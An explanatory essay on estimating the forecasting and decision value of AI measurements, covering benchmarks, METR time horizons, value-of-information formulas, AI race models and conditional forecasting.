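# Estimating the forecasting and decision value of a proposed AI measurement

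## What AI measurements are for and how to tell whether one mattered

An AI measurement is any benchmark, capability test, trial or tracked trend that shows what AI systems can do or what effect they have. People pay for measurements in the hope that the results will improve someone's forecasts or decisions. A funder considering a proposed measurement has to guess whether that will happen before any results exist. The funder also has to guess at the downside, since a good test of what AI cannot yet do gives developers a target to work toward.

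Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, had to make both guesses in 2023, when it published two calls for proposals on measuring large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots. The first offered grants of $0.3 million to $3 million for benchmarks of LLM agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser so that they can pursue a task over many steps. Some experts expected these agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest impact on a few sectors. Existing tests could not resolve this disagreement. Most posed self-contained questions, and most of the few that tested agents used games or simple web look-ups, on which even a perfect score would not have shown how close the agents were to doing consequential work.

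In the call, Open Philanthropy also acknowledged a plausible argument that building better benchmarks might speed up the arrival of dangerous AI. After surveying people who worked on AI risk, it judged the benefits larger and went on to make $25 million in grants. Coefficient Giving later recorded that the second call, which invited trials, polls, interviews and forecasts, led to another $2 million.

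### Four kinds of measurement

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that let people compare models on one scale. Under the first 2023 call, for instance, Open Philanthropy recommended $547,452 for a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark of web-based tasks from the work of software engineers, managers and accountants. "Evaluation" is a broader term. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals*, a follow-up call on capability testing, uses it for the whole process, including the test conditions, the grading and how the tester reports the result.

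A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them, and this can happen quickly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best AI score from 56% to 87.7%. Human experts with PhDs had averaged 69.7%.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help cause severe harm, for example through biology or cyberattack. In an early case described in the 2023 benchmark call, researchers told an agent built on GPT-4 to phish a volunteer, which means tricking them with a fake message and web page. The agent researched its target online and wrote a reasonable email, but its web page looked unconvincing. Such a failure helps to rule out a danger, at least for that model and set-up. Showing that a danger exists takes much harder tasks. Some of the hacking puzzles in Cybench take people days,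 yet Open Philanthropy still regarded it as a test of a precursor to catastrophic cyber capability, because it does not directly test whether a model can discover the most serious unknown software flaws.

An uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. Open Philanthropy asked for more such trials in its second 2023 call and gave the example of a 2022 study by the software company GitHub. Programmers in that study took about one hour to write a small web server with GitHub's Copilot assistant and about two hours without it. An uplift trial measures AI's effect on people's work directly, while a benchmark leaves the reader to infer it, but the trial's result covers only the task tested. Another trial cited in the call found that management consultants with GPT-4 did many tasks faster and better but did some worse.

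A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. The paper that proposed the metric, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the figure for leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The method comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff first pay skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and record how long they take. They then run the AI agent six times on each task and fit a falling S-shaped curve to its successes. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

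1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon.

People easily misread the time horizon. It describes how hard a task is, not how long an AI system can work unattended. It also doesn't mean the system has an even chance of succeeding at every task of that length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third and had mixed results on the rest. The estimates are also rough. In a note for METR, one of the paper's main authors pointed out that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes, had a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

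In May 2026 METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

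### Forecasting value and decision value

A measurement can be worth having for its forecasting value or its decision value. Its forecasting value is how much we should expect the result to change or sharpen beliefs about a later outcome. Its decision value is how much we should expect the result to improve what a named decision-maker does. A measurement can have either one with almost none of the other, so forecasting value is not a reliable stand-in for decision value.

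A measurement can change someone's beliefs without changing any action. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who drafted much of the 2023 calls and now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Despite that uncertainty, the estimate changed Cotra's mind. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that the January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative. But no grant, release or rule depended on those forecasts, so the revision by itself changed no action.

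Anthropic provides the reverse case. In August 2026 it acknowledged in a public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and allowed that the true figure might be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2.03 is negligible for a forecast, but it determines whether a company with a threshold at two has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold.

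How much crossing such a threshold matters depends on what the company has committed to do in response. Companies usually make an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated precaution if a model turns out to have a stated capability. People who disagree about the future can make the same promise because it applies only if the capability appears. This is a large part of its appeal, and it also means that a result can have high decision value for people whose forecasts it barely changes.

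Cotra's prediction was about a later result on the same test, and any new result will shift a forecast of that kind. A funder judging forecasting value should care more about whether a measurement changes beliefs about outcomes outside the test, such as lost jobs or catastrophic harm. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 project in which experts and forecasters debated near-term catastrophic risks, sceptical and worried participants made the same forecasts for scores on MATH and MMLU, two standard benchmarks. If both groups expect the same score, seeing it gives neither much reason to move towards the other's view.

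In its 2023 call for benchmarks, Open Philanthropy tried to select against this. It wanted tests on which a high score should make a sceptic more open to the idea that agents could soon automate large parts of important professions, and a low score should make someone who feared imminent catastrophe less worried. It prioritised construct validity, meaning how closely a score tracks what the test is supposed to measure. It also wanted some tasks that would take an expert at least a few hours, and a scale on which scores would climb gradually instead of jumping from failure to success. To get these qualities, it would accept a benchmark that was expensive, needed human graders, gave different results on different runs or contained only ten or twenty tasks.

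### Who might use a result

A measurement's decision value is its value to a particular person or organization making a particular choice. Forecasters choose what probability or date to publish. AI companies decide whether to train or release a model and with what safeguards. Governments decide whether to require testing or precautions by law, and funders decide which problems to fund. A proposal to "inform policymakers" does not specify any of these choices.

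A recent exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is more specific about who would decide, what they would do and which result would trigger it. It concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's internal record of this loss and argued that the measure could inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied with Anthropic's own curve and described the proposal. Each company would adopt limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Loss may not be the right trigger, because a developer could stay within a loss limit while its models kept improving through reinforcement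 learning, which the measure does not reflect. In this second stage of training, models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things.

### The steering effect

A measurement can also have a steering effect, which is the change in AI development that it causes by existing, for instance because developers train towards it. The METR note on time horizons points out that any task a computer can grade automatically can also serve as a practice environment for reinforcement learning. Anyone who builds a realistic, automatically graded benchmark has therefore built something close to training material. Open Philanthropy's 2023 benchmark call left less room for steering. It barred projects whose main aim was a better agent, but it required every grantee to test at least one agent on the new tasks and accepted that some grantees would improve agent design in the process.

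Publishing a result can also help rivals. Pachocki acknowledged that the loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic chose differently when METR studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but outsiders had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Such redaction may limit the steering effect, but it also makes the result somewhat less useful for forecasting.

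### Three tests of influence

A measurement can be used without influencing a decision. Open Philanthropy noted in 2025 that British and American government institutes had run Cybench and LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released. This shows that the benchmarks were good enough to run, but not whether anyone acted differently because of the scores.

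To say that a measurement moved a forecast or a decision is to make three claims:

1. The change came after the result.
2. The decision-maker gave the result as a reason.
3. The change would probably not have happened without the result.

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic, which estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought forward their forecasts for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly a system that a company would choose over the best human research team working without AI. The most bullish of these forecasters had previously given a 50% chance of such a system before 2029, but now all of them thought it would likely arrive during 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

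The revision easily passes the first test, and the previous forecasts were less than three months old, which leaves little time for other causes. It also passes the second, because Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest of many sources.

The evidence on the third test is mixed. The result was a surprise given the group's own earlier models. The group took METR's figures to imply that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, and even its most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. But the group also extrapolated a graph, published by Anthropic, of how much of Anthropic's research work AI was doing, which gave late 2027. Extrapolating staff members' own reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. Some shortening therefore looks likely even without METR. It is easier to credit the report with the size and speed of the change than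 with its direction.

The third test is the hardest because nobody can observe what would have happened without the result. A strong new model raises test scores and also impresses the people who try it, so opinions can change because of the model and not because of its score. Stated reasons are not enough to show that a result mattered, since an official who has already chosen a policy will cite whichever published number supports it. Results can also affect opinions and decisions before publication, when insiders see drafts or forecasters predict the score, so that publication itself appears to change nothing.

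Some records make it easier to tell whether a measurement changed a belief or a decision. A forecast written down before the result, as Cotra's was, shows what the forecaster believed without it. A rule that names its threshold in advance does the same for a decision, provided the decision-maker can't later dispute whether a reading of 1.97 crosses it. Comparison with similar people who never saw the result would be better still, but governments and AI companies rarely have close enough counterparts.

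## How decision theory prices a measurement before it is made

A funder can check whether a measurement influenced a decision only after paying for it and seeing the result, but decision theory offers a way to estimate its decision value beforehand. The funder lists the results the measurement might produce and works out what the decision-maker would do after each one. The value of information is how much better the average outcome of those choices is than the outcome of choosing today.

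The idea came out of mid-twentieth-century statistics. In the early 1950s the American statistician David Blackwell worked out when one experiment is at least as good as another for everyone, whatever their beliefs and stakes. This holds exactly when someone could reproduce the second experiment's results by adding random noise to the first's. For many pairs, neither experiment can be reproduced from the other in this way, and the better one depends on the decision. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 textbook *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* set out how to calculate the value of a sample of data for a particular decision. In 1966 the engineer Ronald Howard complained in "Information Value Theory" that the standard mathematical measure of information, which tracks how far a message reduces uncertainty, leaves out the losses that uncertainty causes.

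Health economists later adapted the method to medical research. *Value of Information Analysis for Research Decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and colleagues, 2020), written for a task force of the health economics society ISPOR, credits Karl Claxton and David Meltzer with working out how to use the method to set research priorities. Much like a funder of AI measurements, a medical research funder has a limited budget and many proposed studies. It can estimate how much each study's findings would improve later treatment decisions, subtract the study's cost, and rank the proposals by what is left.

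### A safeguard and a test

Suppose a company is about to release an AI model and can add a safeguard that costs $10 million. If the model is dangerous, releasing it without the safeguard causes $100 million in harm, all of which the safeguard would prevent. The company estimates a 5% probability that the model is dangerous. It counts harm to others as its own loss and wants to minimize its expected loss.

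Skipping the safeguard costs 5 on average, and adding it costs 10, so the company should skip it. It should add the safeguard only if the probability of danger is above 10%, which is the safeguard's cost divided by the loss it prevents.

A perfect test would let the company pay for the safeguard only when the model is dangerous, which happens 5% of the time. The average cost would fall from 5 to 0.5, so the most that any measurement of this danger could be worth to this decision is 4.5.

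A real test might catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 models like this one, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 40 of them along with 95 of the 950 harmless models. A flagged model therefore has about a 30% chance of being dangerous (40 in 135), which is enough to justify the safeguard. An unflagged model has about a 1% chance (10 in 865), so the company can skip the safeguard. Over the 1,000 models, the company pays for 135 safeguards and suffers 10 unprevented losses, an average of 2.35 per model. Without the test the average was 5, so the test is worth 2.65 per model.

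If the test wrongly flags half of the harmless models, it flags 515 models in all, 40 of them dangerous. A positive result therefore raises the probability of danger from 5% to about 7.8%, and a negative result lowers it to about 2%. A forecaster might pay for this information. But neither result raises the probability above 10%, so the company skips the safeguard either way, and the test is worth nothing to this decision. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models loses its value for this decision once its false-positive rate reaches about 38%.

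### The general formulas

*Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and colleagues, 2020), the second report from the ISPOR task force, gives formulas that apply to any decision. In these formulas, *d* is an available option, *θ* is the uncertain facts, and *U*(*d*, *θ*) is the payoff from choosing *d* when the facts are *θ*. E is the probability-weighted average over everything still unknown, and max is the highest value that any option gives. In the example, *d* is adding or skipping the safeguard, *θ* is whether the model is dangerous, and *U* is the loss with a minus sign.

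The expected value of perfect information is

EVPI = E[ max *U*(*d*, *θ*) ] − max E[ *U*(*d*, *θ*) ]

In the first term, the decision-maker learns the facts before picking the best option, so the average is taken after the choice. In the second, the decision-maker must pick one option for all cases. The first term is never smaller than the second, because someone who learns the facts could still pick that one option every time.

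A real study produces data *X*, which narrow the uncertainty without removing it. The expected value of sample information is

EVSI = E[ max E[ *U*(*d*, *θ*) | *X* ] ] − max E[ *U*(*d*, *θ*) ]

The bar means "given". For each possible data set, the analyst updates the probabilities, finds the best option and records its expected payoff, then averages these payoffs over all the possible data sets. The safeguard test's value of 2.65 is an EVSI with only two possible data sets.

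A funder may also want to know which uncertainty deserves study. If *φ* is one of the uncertain facts, the expected value of perfect information about it alone (known as partial perfect information) is

EVPPI = E[ max E[ *U*(*d*, *θ*) | *φ* ] ] − max E[ *U*(*d*, *θ*) ]

As Fenwick and colleagues point out, the fact with the highest EVPPI need not be the most uncertain one. Suppose the harm from a dangerous model could be either 5 or 195, with equal chances, which still averages 100. If the company learned the size of the harm but not whether the model was dangerous, its expected loss from skipping the safeguard would be either 0.25 or 9.75. Both are below 10, so the company would skip the safeguard either way. A study that measured the harm exactly would therefore be worth nothing, even though the harm is uncertain by a factor of 39.

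The values of separate facts also don't necessarily sum to the value of learning them together. Learning only whether the model is dangerous is still worth 4.5, but learning both that and the size of the harm is worth 4.625 in total, because the company could then also skip the safeguard on dangerous models that do little harm. Fenwick and colleagues therefore recommend valuing facts as a group when one study would inform them all.

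Analysts can't solve the formulas by hand in most real problems, so they draw perhaps 10,000 random sets of facts from their probability distributions and calculate each option's payoff in each set. Fenwick and colleagues show the method with only five draws and three treatments. The treatment with the best average gives 13 units of health. Picking the best treatment separately in each draw gives 15 on average, so perfect information is worth 2 units per patient. The treatment with the best average was the wrong choice in three of the five draws, but a 60% chance of being wrong doesn't by itself justify more research, because the value of information also depends on how much health each wrong choice loses.

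### The same test at different starting beliefs

The value of a test also depends on the prior, which here is the probability of danger the company assigns before testing. The table changes only the prior, keeping the safeguard at 10 and the harm at 100. Its last column adds a test that misses only 1% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 40% of harmless ones.

| Prior | Best choice with no test | Perfect information | Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | Catches 80%, wrongly flags 50% | Catches 99%, wrongly flags 40% |
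|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Skip | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | Skip | 4.50 | 2.65 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 10% | Either | 9.00 | 6.30 | 2.70 | 5.31 |
| 20% | Add | 8.00 | 3.60 | 0.40 | 4.62 |
| 50% | Add | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.55 |

With the stakes fixed, every kind of information is worth most when the prior is 10%, where the company is indifferent between its options. Below 10%, information helps the company catch dangerous models it would have released unprotected, and above 10% it lets the company skip safeguards it doesn't need. The further the prior is from 10%, the less likely a given test is to change the company's choice. The first real test in the table has no value unless the prior is between about 1.4% and 33%.

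The noisy test that was worthless at 5% is worth 2.7 at 10%. So a funder can call a measurement useless only for someone with particular beliefs and stakes. A measurement aimed at a company or regulator that is close to changing its decision can be worth more than a much better one aimed at somebody who has firmly decided.

The table also illustrates Blackwell's condition. Randomly corrupting the first test's results can reproduce the second test, so the first is at least as good in every row. Neither the first nor the last test can be reproduced from the other this way, and which one is better depends on where the company starts. A company that starts at 5% should prefer the test with few false alarms, because a positive result from that test can justify adding the safeguard. At 20%, the company would add the safeguard without a test, so a negative result is useful only if it is reliable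 enough to justify dropping the safeguard, which favours the test with few misses.

### From one decision to a budget

A measurement that cost a lot to build can still be worth funding if many decisions depend on it. The expected net benefit of sampling is the value across all of those decisions minus the cost of the study:

ENBS = *N* × EVSI − *K*

*K* is the cost, and *N* is the number of decisions the result will inform, with later ones counting for less:

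*N* = Σ *I*(*t*) / (1 + *r*)^*t*, summed from *t* = 0 to *T*

Here *I*(*t*) is the number of decisions in year *t*, *r* is the yearly discount rate, and *T* is the number of years for which the information stays useful. In the five-draw example, Fenwick and colleagues assume 100 patients a year for five years, so the 2 units per patient add up to 943 after discounting. At $50,000 per unit of health, perfect information is worth about $47 million, and a funder should reject any study that costs more. A study that costs less still has to pass the stricter test, since real data are never perfect.

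Suppose the safeguard test costs 15 to build and nothing to run, and the company would use it on four models a year. Each use is worth 2.65, so the test needs six uses to pay for itself. The funder loses money if models saturate the test within a year, but the net benefit is about 6 if it lasts two years. Whether the test is worth funding therefore depends on how long it lasts, which is hard to guess. Fenwick and colleagues note that published health studies tend to use a horizon of one year and then one of 10 to 20 years, with no clear justification, even though the choice can greatly change the answer. AI tests are likely to go out of date much sooner than evidence about a drug, as METR found with its time-horizon tasks.

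The cost should also include what people give up while they wait. In a medical trial, some patients receive the worse treatment until the results are in. If the AI company holds back a release to run the test, and the delay costs more than 2.65 per model, the test would not be worth running even if it were otherwise free.

### Results that arrive late or change nothing

All of these formulas hold only if the decision-maker sees the result in time and acts on it sensibly, and neither is safe to assume. If the company ignored half of the positive results, the test's value would fall by half, from 2.65 to about 1.3.

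Lateness can be worse. Suppose the company releases the model before the result arrives, and by then half of the harm from a dangerous model has already happened. The safeguard still costs 10 but can now prevent a loss of only 50. The value of the test drops to 0.65, about a quarter of what it was. Once about two-thirds of the harm has happened, the test is worth nothing, because even a positive result no longer justifies the safeguard.

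Health economists distinguish the value of a finding from the value of getting people to act on it. Fenwick, Claxton and Sculpher (2008), in *The Value of Implementation and the Value of Information*, compare the four combinations of current or perfect knowledge with current or perfect practice. One of their cases is orlistat, an obesity drug that about half of eligible British patients were receiving. They value the current position at £82 per patient. This would rise to £163 if everyone followed the existing evidence, and to £187 if the evidence were also perfect. Better practice was therefore worth up to £81 per patient, and better evidence only a further £24. Across all eligible patients, these gains came to £6.8 million and £2.0 million respectively.

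In another case, dentists were removing healthy wisdom teeth from about 80% of the patients in question, although the evidence showed that they shouldn't. More research was worth almost nothing because little doubt remained, but persuading dentists to stop was worth up to £5.7 million. A funder who looked only at how often dentists made the wrong choice might have paid for another trial.

The 2008 paper also defines a "realizable" value, which is what research achieves if nobody makes a separate effort to change practice. This value is zero if practitioners carry on as before, and it can be negative if a finding leads them to make worse decisions. Clinicians might prescribe a drug more after seeing stronger evidence that it works, even though it still costs too much for the good it does. The noisy safeguard test carries the same risk. If the company added the safeguard after every positive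 result, its average loss would rise from 5 without the test to 6.15 with it.

A funder of AI measurements should therefore ask what stops people from acting on existing results. If the obstacle is doubt about what models can do, a better test may help. If companies or governments already have a convincing result and haven't responded, the funder may achieve more by paying for work on an if-then commitment, or for staff at a regulator who can use the next result. The two kinds of spending can also support each other, because a test is less likely to be wasted if a precaution is already tied to its result.

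### How information can hurt rivals

A person who reasons correctly and chooses alone can never expect to lose by receiving free information, because they can always ignore it. This guarantee no longer holds when other people also see the result and change what they do.

In the classic demonstration, *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer asked how much a community should pay an outsider to tell everyone which of several possible futures was coming. His answer was nothing, because the community would have no more goods than before. Each person would pay to know first and trade on the knowledge, but the gains would come from neighbours.

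Public knowledge can also leave everyone worse off. For example, two farmers might know that a flood will destroy one of their harvests, but not which one. Each harvest is worth 100. If they agree beforehand to share, both are certain of 50. If a forecaster announces which field will flood before they can agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, so before the announcement each farmer faces an even chance of 100 or nothing. The total is the same, but anyone who dislikes risk would prefer no forecast. Hirshleifer's argument applies when people can only trade what they have. If the farmers could build a flood wall, the forecast might be worth a great deal. AI measurements can lead to better safeguards, so they are partly like a forecast that comes in time to build the wall.

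Rivals can hurt each other with information in a race as well as in trading. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The paper solves for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team gains by changing only its own safety level.

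Take two teams with the highest enmity (*e* = 1) and *μ* = 2, which means that capabilities can differ by up to twice as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give these probabilities of disaster:

- If neither team knows any capability, even its own, both choose full safety and the probability is 0.
- If each team knows only its own, weak teams cut corners to stay in the race, and the probability is 33%.
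- If both capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, and the probability is 42%.

The effect of the second step, from private to public knowledge, reverses when enmity is low and capability matters less. With *e* and *μ* both at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 50% when teams know nothing, 78% when each team knows only its own capability, and 67% when all capabilities are public. Knowing nothing is the safest in both cases, but no funder can return AI companies to that position. The practical choice is therefore between private and public knowledge, and the model ranks those two differently in the two cases.

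It becomes less stable still when luck enters. In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the other side win sometimes. They study two states, and the chance that state *i* beats state *j* is

e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ))

where *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race, and e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss. When *m* is very large, the state with the higher *k* wins almost every time. Public information has two effects in this model. States that find they are far apart compete less, and states that find they are close drop their precautions. Unless decisiveness is high, the first effect is the larger one, and public information about capabilities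 makes disaster less likely than private information does.

Some newer work supports this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms approach a rising safety threshold, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a large gap always calms a race, though its race was short and simplified, and the finding came from an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not preregistered. So a funder can't assume that publishing capability results makes a race either more dangerous or safer. The effect depends largely on how far a small lead decides the outcome, which nobody has measured for AI.

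A measurement of danger can also reveal progress, even if it contains no technical detail. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a dangerous capability. Publishing the evidence helps outsiders defend themselves, but a rival may infer that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. Suppose the warning cuts the probability of an accident by *σ*, the rival speeds up with probability *x*, and speeding up adds *δ* to the probability of an accident. The warning lowers the overall probability of an accident only if *σ* > *xδ*.

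A laboratory that publishes only to avoid an accident that would hurt it too will publish only when this condition holds, because it shares the harm from faster rivals. Paying for publication weakens this safeguard. The laboratory may then publish useful warnings it would have kept back, but it may also publish warnings for which *xδ* is the larger number. In Ding's model, a payment lowers accident risk only when the laboratory has little of its own to lose from an accident, and then only up to a limit. Offering a confidential channel alongside public reporting can also make rivals less likely to speed up after each public warning. A funder therefore has reason to value the measurement and its publication separately.

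### What if the inputs are guesses?

The obvious objection is that the numbers are made up. Nobody knows that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, that the harm would be 100, or that the test would catch 80% of dangerous models. The result of 2.65 looks precise only because these guesses are stated as exact numbers.

One reply is that the funder can't avoid making these judgements. The health economist Karl Claxton says in a set of slides that they are either implicit or informed by explicit analysis (Claxton, *Value of information analysis*). The usual alternative is to seek a consensus among experts, but Minelli and Baio (2015) object in *Value of Information* that this tends to lack transparency and can let special interests sway the result. A bad explicit number can also do harm if people trust it more than they would have trusted a hunch. The better reply is that a funder often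 doesn't need a precise number.

A measurement that informs a single decision about whether to buy a safeguard is never worth more than the safeguard costs, because the company could always buy the safeguard without measuring. If the safeguard costs 10 and the possible loss is 100, the measurement is worth at most 9, whatever the probability of danger. A funder with no idea of that probability can still reject a test that costs 12 and would inform only one such decision.

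Break-even points help with the closer cases. If the prior stays at 5% and the first test costs 1 per model, the test is worth running when the harm from a dangerous model is between about 59 and 765, so a funder doesn't need to know whether the harm would be 100 or 700. The choice between that test and the one with few misses depends on whether the prior is above or below about 15%, which is much easier to judge than the exact prior.

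Sometimes the plausible range includes a break-even point, and then the method doesn't give a clear answer. If the harm could be 1,000, the company should add the safeguard even when the probability of danger is only 1%. A negative result from the first test leaves the probability slightly above that, so the company adds the safeguard after either result and the test is worth nothing. This is a problem for measurements of catastrophic risk, where estimates of harm easily differ by a factor of ten. But the funder does at least learn that the proposed test should have far fewer misses when the stakes are that high.

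Ranges don't account for anything the analyst left out. Rothery and colleagues warn that people often ignore uncertainty about a model's structure, which amounts to assuming that the model is perfect. They describe a quicker method for funders who lack the time to build a full model, but it suits studies that capture all the important differences in outcome while they run. An AI capability test rarely does this, because it shows what an AI model can do and someone still has to estimate how much harm would follow. Fenwick and colleagues add that no analysis can include possibilities nobody has thought of, so a study may turn out to be valuable for reasons missing from its proposal.

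Health research offers only modest evidence that the method works in practice. Fenwick and colleagues cite pilot projects in Britain and the United States but say that use in real decisions remains limited, partly because people find the analysis complex and hard to interpret. An editorial on their work, *A Step Closer to Better Research Prioritization*, says that research funders don't use such methods routinely. Researchers who do use them often stop before calculating the EVSI and the ENBS, the two figures that a funder would need to compare specific proposals. *Value of information analyses for advanced cell therapies*, a systematic review, found no study that had calculated either one.

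A funder of AI measurements could reasonably start with the steps that take little work. It can name the decision, find the probability at which the decision-maker would switch, and ask whether any plausible result would move their estimate past that point. If none would, the decision value is zero, however well the other inputs are estimated.

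## Asking forecasters in advance what a result would change

To tell whether a result could push someone past a threshold, a funder has to know what that person would believe after each possible result. One way to find out is to describe the test to forecasters before anyone builds it and collect conditional forecasts, which are probabilities given assuming a stated event or test result has occurred.

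The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this with questions about AI since 2022. It has mostly asked what would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by 2100. The same method would work for a nearer outcome, such as job losses.

### From three probabilities to a score

Each forecaster gives three numbers: the probability of the outcome, the probability of the test result, and the probability of the outcome if the result occurs. These determine the probability of the outcome if the result does not occur, because the overall probability of the outcome must equal the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the chances that the result does and does not occur.

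Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a certain kind of disaster. They think a model has a 20% chance of passing a proposed test, and a pass would raise their probability of disaster to 30%. A failure must then lower it to 5%, because 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

The arithmetic also exposes inconsistent answers. If the same person had said that a pass would raise the probability of disaster to 60%, a pass followed by disaster would have a probability of 12%, which is more than the 10% they gave for disaster overall. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that even skilled forecasters often made this mistake at first and had to revise their answers.

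To compare tests, the institute's researchers turn these numbers into one score. They start with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When the probability of a yes-or-no outcome moves from *p* to *q*, the divergence is

KL(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

They average this over the possible results and divide by the entropy of the outcome, which measures how uncertain the forecaster is to begin with:

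score = [ *r* KL(*q*₁, *p*) + (1 − *r*) KL(*q*₀, *p*) ] / [ −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) ]

Here *r* is the probability of the result, *q*₁ is the forecast if it occurs and *q*₀ is the forecast if it doesn't. In the example, the divergence is 0.154 after a pass and 0.017 after a failure, for an average of 0.044. The entropy of a 10% forecast is 0.325, so the score is about 13.6%. A result that revealed for certain whether the disaster would happen would score 100%. A failure moves the forecast much less than a pass, but it still accounts for about 30% of the score because it is four times as likely.

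Dividing by the entropy lets researchers compare people who start from very different beliefs. Without this step, every question would score close to zero for someone who is almost sure that AI won't cause extinction. But the same percentage can then represent very different absolute amounts of uncertainty. One percent of the entropy is about 63 times as large for someone who puts the probability of extinction at 20% as for someone who puts it at 0.1%.

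McCaslin and colleagues call their measure "value of information". It measures only forecasting value because, unlike the formulas health economists use, it includes no options or payoffs.

### Seventy-five questions from 24 interviews

In the conditional-trees study, McCaslin and colleagues looked for questions that would score well. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100. The interviewee then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would greatly change that probability. Most interviews covered three dates in turn, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070, so the answers formed a branching tree of events leading to the final outcome.

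A team of question writers turned the interviewees' suggestions into 75 precise questions, often with numerical thresholds. For example, one expert worried about AI systems keeping people from controlling their own lives. In response, the team wrote a question about, among other things, whether by 2030 AI systems will have stopped at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

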